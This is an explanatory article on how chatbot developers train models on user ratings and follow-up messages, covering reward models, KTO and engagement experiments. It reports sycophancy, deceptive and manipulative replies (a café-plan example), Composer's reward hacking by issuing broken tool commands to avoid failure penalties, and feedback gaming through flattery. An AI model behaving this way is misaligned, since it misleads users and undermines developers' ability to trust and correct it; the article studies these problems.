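# Training AI Chatbots on User Feedback: Privacy, Sycophancy and Manipulation

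## What is deployment feedback, and why do developers train on it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies keep adjusting their models after release, partly by using deployment feedback, which is information about a model's answers that comes from users of the live product rather than from people the developer pays to judge answers. Users provide this feedback when they click a thumbs-up, ask for a different answer, reword a question that the model misunderstood, or accept a suggested line of code. A developer can use the feedback just to monitor the product. It can also train on the feedback, which means changing the model so that it produces more of the kinds of answers that users reacted well to.

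### How developers make a chatbot

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, likens the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. The model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. To correct this, the developer uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers written by people or other models.

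Reinforcement learning comes last, and it is the stage where user ratings have most of their effect. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The developer presents a prompt, the model writes answers, the developer scores them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward signal, usually combines several measures. OpenAI's include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight each measure gets strongly affects how the resulting model behaves.

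The scores for early chatbots came from paid raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors first wrote example answers for fine-tuning, then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Forty people cannot score every answer that a model produces during reinforcement learning, so the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Its predictions served as the reward signal. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

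Most of the prompts in this work came from OpenAI's customers, but paid contractors judged the answers. Ouyang and colleagues note that a contractor who reads someone else's prompt has to guess what that person wanted, and may guess wrong. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Paid raters also don't always know the subject. In December 2024, Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* described a new Google directive that required contractors to judge answers outside their expertise.

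### Users as a second source

The person who asked the question can better say what they meant, and may already be reacting to the answer in ways a developer can record. Some of these reactions are deliberate ratings, called explicit feedback. Chat apps usually collect them through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has the same buttons for its suggestions. Chai, a companion app whose characters play friends, mentors or fictional figures, asks users to rate some of its messages from one to four stars.

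Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer treats as a rating, although the user did not mean it as one. Someone who rephrases a question to a chat app probably did not get what they needed the first time. On a companion app, continuing the conversation counts in favour of the last message, and asking for a replacement counts against it. In a coding tool, the obvious signal is whether the programmer keeps the code, and GitHub lists suggestions that users accepted or modified among the data on which it may train. These readings can be crude. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a guide from the reinforcement learning software project RLinf, describes a code editor plugin modified to count pressing Tab as accepting a suggestion. Any other edit, or ten seconds without Tab, counts as rejecting it, even if the programmer has only looked away to answer the phone.

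Researchers use the terms "explicit" and "implicit" feedback in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper on training on heart emojis, calls the hearts implicit, though a user who holds a finger on a message and picks a heart is plainly rating it.

Suppose a woman tells Claude about her manager and her health, asks for help with a resignation letter, and gives the draft a thumbs-up. Although she rated only one answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and separates it from her user ID before using it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. It may then use the conversation for training. Similarly, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that clicking either thumb allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted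 out of training in general.

Stored conversations have to be converted into a format that training software can use. In the format Han and colleagues used at Meta, each example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the model's answer, and a label, which was 1 if the user had reacted with a heart and 0 if not. The details about the woman's manager and her health would be included as context, but her opinion of the letter would be recorded only as a 1 or a 0. A 1 would not show whether she liked the letter's wording, its speed, or the fact that it took her side.

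It is often hard to find out how much of this material a given model is trained on. Anthropic (2026) says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, may include user data from feedback or bug reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of developers' openness, Google did not disclose which usage data it trains its flagship model on.

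### The case for using it, and for caution

The simplest reason to train on user feedback is cost. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that user feedback is free to the company that collects it, that pleasing users is good for business, and that individuals' reactions could let a developer fit a model to each person's tastes. User feedback is also plentiful. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, far more than any workforce of paid raters could.

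Feedback from a live product is also current. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that by March 2026 Cursor could use reactions to one version of Composer, its larger coding model, to train a new version about every five hours. They also note that training on real users' feedback removes the need to simulate users. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

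The argument for user feedback that most persuades researchers at Meta is that it reflects users' own preferences. Paid raters follow the developer's guidelines, so a model trained on their judgements learns what the developer thinks users ought to want. Han and colleagues argue that raters can't stand in for users once a product serves people with very different goals and values. This argument has some merit, but guidelines are also useful because they let a developer tell raters to check facts, compare two answers side by side and mark down flattery. Developers can't require this of users, who normally see one answer and rate it only if they feel like it.

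Most of the evidence that the data improves products comes from the companies that collect it. GitHub says that adding data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gave no figures, and it made the claim while announcing that it would train on individual customers' data from April 2026 unless they opted out. It is a good sign that users accept more suggestions, but this doesn't establish that the accepted code is better.

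User approval is only a proxy for benefit. Users may rate an answer long before its consequences arrive, or may not be able to see what the chatbot did, and some people like being agreed with. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signal for that update. Training on feedback also raises privacy concerns, because rated conversations may contain sensitive information. In its account of the update, OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" to a degree it had not seen a year earlier. A rated conversation may therefore be about a marriage, a debt or an illness, and a user who rates the last answer may not be thinking of the messages before it.

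### Sycophancy, deception, manipulation and reward hacking

Writers on the subject use several overlapping terms for what can go wrong. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a plan to open a café with borrowed money. The plan is weak because rent would take most of the expected income.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. A sycophantic chatbot calls a user's plan for a café wonderful and says little about the rent. OpenAI also uses the word for validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Anthropic tests for sycophancy with an automatic classifier that checks whether Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, gives praise in proportion to merit and speaks frankly whatever the person wants to hear (quoted in Willison, 2026). A chatbot that raises the problem of the rent but drops it as soon as the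 user seems hurt would also fail this test.

Deception means leading the user to believe something false. For example, the chatbot says it compared the rent with others in the area and found it reasonable, when it made no comparison. Manipulation means steering people by exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. For example, the user mentions that his sister has doubts, and the chatbot replies that families often hold back ambitious people, and that people who wait never open anything. This could all be true, and he may not like hearing it, but it still pushes him towards signing the lease.

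The term reward hacking describes how training produced a behaviour, not what the behaviour does to the user. It means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve what the reward was meant to measure. If the chatbot praises the café because praise earned thumbs-ups in training, the praise is both reward hacking and sycophancy, but if the model picked up a gushing style from the web, it is only sycophancy. Reward hacking need not involve the user. Jackson and colleagues found that their training system was discarding every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer came to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so escaped the penalty for failing. The researchers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Williams and colleagues use the term feedback gaming for reward hacking aimed at the person who rates, whether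 by flattery, deception or manipulation.

### Early history

Training on users' behaviour is older than chatbots. Search engines were learning from logs of users' clicks by the early 2000s, and recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show, routinely train on users' reactions. Training chatbots this way was still a research project in August 2022, when Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the chatbot was released to learn from the people who talked to it, and that this training would happen in large batches rather than live. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down brought up a list of possible reasons.

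In June 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reported the results and presented a successor, BlenderBot 3x. In the first three and a half months, 31% of users had given some feedback. About three in ten participants had been abusive or had tried to trick the bot, so the researchers could not simply trust the feedback, and they paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages again. The thumbs-ups were fairly reliable. Crowdworkers rated 90% of the liked messages good, compared with 83% of messages without any reaction. Complaints were less reliable, as crowdworkers thought 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical were good.

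Training on this material raised the share of responses that evaluators judged good from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3x's predecessor to 94.4% for BlenderBot 3x. The gain cannot be attributed to user feedback alone, because the reward model learned from both users' clicks and crowdworkers' labels.

Chai had a more commercial aim, which was to keep people talking and bring them back. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described its method in March 2023. They gave each past message a label y, equal to 1 if the message seemed engaging and 0 if not, and took the label from what the user did next. One version set y to 1 if the user kept talking, another if the user did not ask for a replacement, and another if both held. A reward model then learned to estimate, for a message r that follows a conversation h,

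R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h),

which is the probability that the message would engage the user. The chatbot itself stayed as it was. For each turn it wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest R.

Irvine and colleagues ran a thirty-day A/B test, giving each of the three versions to a separate, randomly chosen group of new users and comparing what the groups did. The figures are changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

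| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three signals, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. Two reasonable interpretations of the same users' behaviour led to noticeably different products, and a developer who measured only conversation length would have picked the wrong one by Chai's own standard, retention. Irvine and colleagues took long conversations and returning users as signs of enjoyment, which is a reasonable guess for an entertainment app, but they did not ask users whether the time had done them any good.

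## How much do users' ratings and follow-up messages reveal?

Users leave most answers unrated. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant. Every answer came with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and the developers clicked one on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Heart reactions at Meta were rarer, at about 0.1%.

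Because ratings are so rare, researchers also look at what users type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model grade the mood of each message that followed an answer, and it found a positive or negative mood in about 8% of turns. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. That ratio probably exaggerates how often the assistant failed relative to how often it succeeded, because users have more reason to reply when an answer fails. For example, a programmer has to complain to get broken code fixed but doesn't need to reply if the code runs.

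### Sorting the follow-up messages

Chat products show a similar pattern. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, sampled 10,000 exchanges from it and had a language model classify each user's next message. About 82% of these messages were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a sample of 200 messages that the researchers read themselves, most of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The negative labels were mostly correct, but some of those users were complaining after the model had rightly refused a request. Training on such complaints, even though they are sincere, teaches the model to stop refusing.

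The amount of feedback found in a set of logs depends heavily on how researchers define it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also sorted WildChat messages and put 26.5% of them in a category for second attempts that contain feedback. Excluding the opening message of each conversation, the share is about 36%, twice the share that Peng and colleagues called negative. The category is broader because it includes messages in which users only added a detail to their request.

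Researchers disagree about whether some follow-up messages are positive or negative feedback. Suppose someone asks about a medicine and replies to the answer with "what about side effects?" Peng and colleagues treat a follow-up question on the same subject as a sign of interest, so it counts in the answer's favour. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat a request for missing information as negative feedback, so the same message could count against the answer. Both readings are sensible, and the message alone doesn't show which is right.

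Automatic labelling adds errors of its own. When Liu and colleagues labelled whole conversations by hand, they agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the messages they marked. Peng and colleagues used a larger model and saw little noise in their finished data, though they checked only 100 examples.

### From labels to a reward model

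To build a reward model, Peng and colleagues used a labelling model to sort follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The labelling model had to choose neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level. Praise was scarce, so the researchers also counted a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive message within two turns. This added about 12,000 examples. The labelling model also re-examined complaints about refusals and corrected 572 labels. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, the researchers had about 186,000 examples, each with a conversation, an answer and a level y from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

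The reward model learned to estimate, for an answer x in its conversation, how likely the user's reaction was to lie above each level. Its score is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x),

which is the average level of reaction it expects. Suppose it gives an answer a 90% chance of doing better than outright rejection, a 60% chance of doing better than a correction, and a 10% chance of explicit satisfaction. The score is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6.

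The results were mixed. On the hard part of the RM-Bench test, where length and style are misleading clues to the better answer, the larger of the two reward models chose correctly 69.7% of the time. The best of the conventional reward models it was compared with, which learned from pairs of answers ranked by preference, scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, the larger model scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%. Peng and colleagues suggest that their model did well on RM-Bench because real users complain about long, wrong answers.

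They also used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Llama generated eight answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best and the worst, and the training made Llama more likely to write answers like the best one. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using a conventional reward model. So follow-up messages contain enough information to improve a model, at least after heavy cleaning.

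Cleaning the data had a large effect on how the smaller reward model treated refusals. On test questions that a model should refuse, it preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time. When the researchers retrained it without correcting unfair complaints about refusals, the figure fell to 28.5%, even though the correction involved only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. Refusals are rare in chat logs, so a few hundred annoyed users can supply most of what a reward model learns about refusals.

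### What a model could learn from "no, shorter"

Suppose a user asks how a fixed-rate mortgage works, gets six paragraphs, and writes "no, shorter". A labelling model would almost certainly mark this as negative. But the model being trained could draw any of these lessons:

- This answer was too long for this user at this moment, perhaps because they were reading on a phone.
- This user likes short answers to everything.
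- Anyone who asks about mortgages wants a short answer.
- All answers should be shorter.
- The user asked for two sentences at the start, and the model should have obeyed.
- The explanation was fine and only needed trimming.
- The explanation was confusing, and the user wants a simpler one.

A thumbs-down is consistent with every item on the list. A follow-up message like "no, shorter" rules out very few of them, although the rest of the conversation may help. A developer who trains on that message still has to decide what the model should learn from it, and much of the disagreement about whether user feedback is useful is about that decision.

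### Does it help to use what the user said?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the mere fact that someone complained. They collected conversations in which users had criticised an answer. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of chats from a website where people compare models. They had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each criticised answer, one that took the complaint into account and one that answered the original question from scratch. They trained two older models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the replacements.

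GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for the benchmark, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, using the complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
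| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved MT-Bench scores in three of four cases but lowered WildBench scores in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on failures may help with easy tasks but not with much harder ones. Their other possible explanation is that the training taught the models to guess at unstated wishes, whereas WildBench users say clearly what they want.

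The second explanation seems more convincing, because it follows from how the training worked. In the mortgage example, the model would be trained on the original question and a short answer, without the message that asked for brevity. It would learn to give a short answer to anyone who asks about mortgages. Guessing what users want in this way may do no harm when a question is vague, but the guess can conflict with the instructions in a request that already specifies the length, format and audience. However, Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

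Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, object that the scoring is at fault. They had models revise criticised answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the researchers asked a stronger Gemini model which revision was better. It preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% from Qwen. It tended to favour changes of style over corrections of substance.

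This is a problem for Liu and colleagues, who also relied on AI judges, but it does not fully answer their findings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, and on real conversations their automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. They also excluded complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. Even a perfect judge would mark down a vegan recipe for someone who had asked for carbonara. When they asked a language model which complaints should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, it accepted only 47.9%.

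### Learning about one user, or about everyone

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, got better results from WildChat by linking what the chatbot learned from feedback to the user who gave it. They used a language model to summarise what each user tends to like, based on past conversations, in a short "persona". If a user often wrote "no, shorter", the persona would mention brevity, and the chatbot would learn to give short answers to people with that persona.

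They built two training methods on this idea. In User-Guided Rewrites, the model revises an answer to fit the user's follow-up message, then learns to prefer the revision to the original. User-Based Rewards handles requests without a follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model given the persona picks the best and the worst, and the model learns to prefer the best.

The researchers tested both methods, User-Guided Rewrites and User-Based Rewards, on Llama 3.1 8B. An OpenAI model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 52.0% after User-Guided Rewrites and 51.3% after User-Based Rewards. In a small study, ten people compared the trained models with the original Llama. The model trained with User-Guided Rewrites won 72.6% of the time, and the one trained with User-Based Rewards won 74.0%.

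These gains are large, but what users said accounts for only part of them. When the model redid the answers without seeing the complaints, it still won 46.3% of the comparisons with ChatGPT. The gains also depended on filtering out low-quality examples, including revisions that a reward model scored below the original. Without the filter, the gain from User-Guided Rewrites on conversations like these shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Liu and colleagues used neither personas nor this kind of filter, which may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

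*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to separate feedback that applies to everyone from feedback that applies only in context. The system splits a follow-up message into parts and classifies each one. A part is a "Fix" if every fully acceptable answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, and it should change the model's default behaviour. A part that is compatible with the request but optional is a "Spec" and should apply only in similar circumstances. Anything vague, contradictory or unrelated is "Null", and the model learns nothing from it. For example, "shorter" is a Fix if the user had asked for two sentences about mortgages, but a Spec if they had set no limit.

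Qwen3-8B classified about 19% of the parts of real feedback from WildChat as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. By this standard, a developer who let all of it change the default would be wrong about four times out of five.

Li and colleagues train two small sets of extra parameters, a generalist and a specialist, on top of the same model. The generalist learns from Fixes and writes a default answer. The specialist learns from Specs, reads the request and the default answer, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. After training on real feedback, the larger of their two models, Ministral 14B, gained about 3.8 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The specialist needed training examples in which the right choice was to leave the answer alone. Without them, the IFEval score fell from 69.7%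 to 57.6%, which fits the suspicion that guessing what users want gets in the way of following their instructions.

Both models also improved on another benchmark, where a language model played the user. But Li and colleagues judged 97% of the simulated feedback fully usable, meaning relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on, compared with only about half of the real feedback. Results from simulated users are therefore likely to overstate how well any method that learns from users' comments would work with real people.

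### Who rates and who stays silent

The people who react to an answer are not a random sample of the people who read it. Jin and colleagues estimated the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations, and found that 36% liked concise answers while 50% liked long, detailed ones. Suppose that among 1,000 such users, 10% of those who like concise answers complain about length, but only 2% of those who like detail ask for more. The developer receives 36 requests for shorter answers and 10 for longer ones. If it shortens the chatbot's answers because most of the requests are for shorter ones, it will annoy the 500 users who like detail.

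When users give no feedback, it is hard to tell whether they are satisfied or have given up. At Google, developers whose messages had been more negative were slightly less likely to be using the assistant a month later. The correlation was weak (0.15), and many other things affect whether someone keeps using a tool. But people who leave stop giving feedback, so later data comes from users who found the product tolerable enough to keep using.

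In the LMSYS logs, Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were of lower quality than average. Many came from users trying to get a model to break its rules, who praised it when it complied to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some that broke the rules.

Collecting feedback from more people can improve a model, even when the amount of data stays about the same. Jin and colleagues trained a better model on data from 1,268 users than on a similar amount from just 10. Peng and colleagues also got better reward models when they drew the same number of examples from ten times as many users. But having many users doesn't fully protect a model from manipulation. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a few malicious raters could shift what small models state as fact.

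It is also unclear how far these findings apply to commercial products. As *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) notes, few open datasets of real conversations exist, so researchers reuse the same ones. People who trade their chat logs for free access, or who visit a website to compare models, may react differently from people who pay for a chatbot and use it at work.

Even honest, typical users can react only to what they can see. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied very small models that trained every night on the day's apparent successes, which a second model identified from simulated users' reactions. In one experiment, the users were customers who could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they could not check whether the assistant had done what they asked. The second model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the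 "successes" it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Interpreting the reactions better would not have helped, because the customers did not know that anything had gone wrong.

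## How is a rating turned into a change in the model?

A thumbs-up changes a model only after the developer converts it into a number that training can raise or lower. Developers usually do this in one of two ways. They can train a second model to predict how users will react, then reward the chatbot for answers that the second model predicts users will like. Or they can skip the second model and train the chatbot directly on the answers that users rated.

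### Predicting the reaction

A user-signal model predicts users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes several that Meta built for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each estimated the chance of a single reaction, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or another message within ten minutes.

The method resembles Chai's. Each past answer has a label s, which is 1 if the reaction followed and 0 if it did not, and the user-signal model estimates the probability p that s is 1. Training then adjusts the model to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

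loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms counts for each example, because s is either 1 or 0. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that an answer will get a thumbs-up. If the user clicks it, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, and training raises the estimate for similar answers. If the user doesn't, the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22, and training lowers the estimate a little. Over many examples, the loss is smallest when the predictions match how often users react.

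When a reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, the prompt can't be the reason one answer did better. Users rate single answers rather than pairs, and Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses without pairs. They took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, kept one random answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on those answers. It was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on the pairs, and the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew.

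This result probably makes real ratings look more usable than they are. The researchers dropped answers at random, so the kind of prompt didn't predict the label, whereas in a live product it often does. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A user-signal model can therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning much about what makes an answer good.

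They found other biases too. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and clicked it on the full answer that came later, so the models favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, and the models learned to score flattery highly. The models also gave too much weight to how happy the user seemed before the answer.

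### Mixing the prediction with other rewards

The simplest way to combine the predicted reaction with other rewards is to add them up:

R = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × predicted reaction

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are numbers that the developer chooses. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

average R − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's. A larger β penalises that movement more heavily. Without this penalty, training can push the model into producing odd or even ungrammatical text that happens to score well. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it doesn't correct a reward model that gives higher scores to the wrong answers.

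Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, argue against using one sum for everything. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Their method, also from Meta, sorts prompts into tasks and gives each task its own reward model. One version of it works as follows:

1. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt.
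2. Automatic checks throw out answers that break a rule for that task, such as code that fails its tests.
3. A limit on drift throws out answers that have become much more probable than they were under the starting model.
4. The task's reward model picks the best of the remaining answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write it.

The developer's weights set how strongly each task's updates count. One task rewarded answers that users were likely to "like", and the average score on it rose from 0.59 to as much as 0.81. However, Xu and colleagues measured this with the same predictor that had supplied the training data. The rise shows that the chatbot learned to give answers that the predictor scored higher, but it doesn't show whether people liked those answers any better.

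Separate tasks also avoid a problem of scale. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when developers add rewards together, the one with the largest scale can dominate. In Meta's later work on hearts, helpfulness scores averaged about 1.5, while the predicted chance of a heart averaged about 0.02. If the two had simply been added together, the predicted hearts would have had little influence, even with a fairly large weight.

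### Training directly on thumbs

The best-known method that needs no reward model is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It requires a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't supply. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an alternative that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly than gains.

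For a prompt x and an answer y, KTO first computes

r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It then gives the answer a value v:

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the user liked it

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the user disliked it

The loss is the average of λ − v over all the rated answers, where λ is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the rating. The terms have these meanings:

- **r** is how much more probable the answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. It starts at zero.
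- **z₀** is the reference point, the average of r over the answers the model would now give.
- **σ** is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- **β** controls how quickly σ levels off as r moves away from z₀.
- **λ_D and λ_U** are the weights on liked and disliked answers.

Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1, z₀ is 2, and r is 10 for some answer. If the user liked it, v is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is 0.31. If the user disliked it, v is 0.31 and the loss is 0.69. Training can reduce the loss by making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable. An r of 10 means that the whole answer is about 22,000 times as probable as before. For an answer of 200 words or word fragments, that averages out to an increase of about 5% in the probability of each one.

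If the model shifts its answers in general, the reference point z₀ rises along with r, so the loss barely improves. The loss falls more if the model learns what sets the liked answers apart. Computing z₀ exactly would require generating many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and average the values of r, using zero if the average is negative.

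Because σ is flat at both ends, an example has almost no effect on training when r is very far from z₀. This is useful if a user accidentally gives a terrible answer a thumbs-up, because the model will probably give that answer a very low probability, so the click will have little effect under KTO. But a correct rating can have little effect for the same reason, and the model can then fail to learn something difficult but important.

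The weights compensate for the imbalance between praise and complaints. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that λ_D times the number of liked answers is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U times the number of disliked ones. If thumbs ratings had the same ratio as the messages in the Google logs, about seven negative to one positive, a developer would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 7 and 10.5. The researchers used equal weights by default, so standard KTO does not treat losses as worse than gains, despite its name.

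KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because each rated answer contributes to the loss by itself. To check that KTO did not depend on pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B on only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Its answers beat the dataset's own preferred answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained by DPO on the full pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, so KTO roughly matched DPO with much less data.

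These tests still used ratings from people who had compared answers. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) point out a further problem with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-ups will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-downs from coding prompts. They correct for this by weighting each thumbs-down by how common that kind of prompt is among thumbs-ups, divided by how common it is among thumbs-downs. If writing made up 80% of the thumbs-ups and 20% of the thumbs-downs, and coding made up the rest, a thumbs-down on writing would have a weight of 4 and a thumbs-down on code would have a weight of 0.25. Jung and colleagues report that this worked better than KTO on two small models, although their ratings came from a dataset of scored answers instead of live users.

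KTO and user-signal models both fit a classifier to users' reactions. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes or no. A user-signal model is a separate classifier, while KTO uses the chatbot's own probabilities to classify.

User-signal models and KTO differ more in practice. A user-signal model can score answers that no user has seen, so a developer can use it to compare candidate models before release. KTO is simpler and needs only the answers that users rated, and Williams and colleagues chose it for their experiments with simulated users. But KTO needs bad answers as well as good ones, which makes it hard to use with hearts, since someone who doesn't leave a heart may still have liked the answer. A user-signal model avoids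 this problem because it only estimates how often users leave hearts.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

The fullest public account of a user-signal model in a live product comes from Han and colleagues, who trained Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, to get heart reactions. They first compared how hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs correlated with retention, counting new users as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in share, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs-ups and 7% lower for thumbs-downs.

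The comparison accounted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't rule out that people who already enjoy chatbots both leave more hearts and come back more often. If so, a model that wins more hearts would not keep more users.

The researchers built a training set of a million examples in which hearts made up 10%, instead of the usual 0.1%. This gives the model far more positive examples to learn from, but it also makes the scores overstate the chance of a heart. At 0.1%, the odds of a heart are 1 to 999, and at 10% they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. A score of 0.5 therefore means true odds of 1 to 111, or a chance of about 0.9%, which is still nine times the average. Correcting the scores doesn't change the ranking of answers, so it makes no difference when the model only has to pick the best of several.

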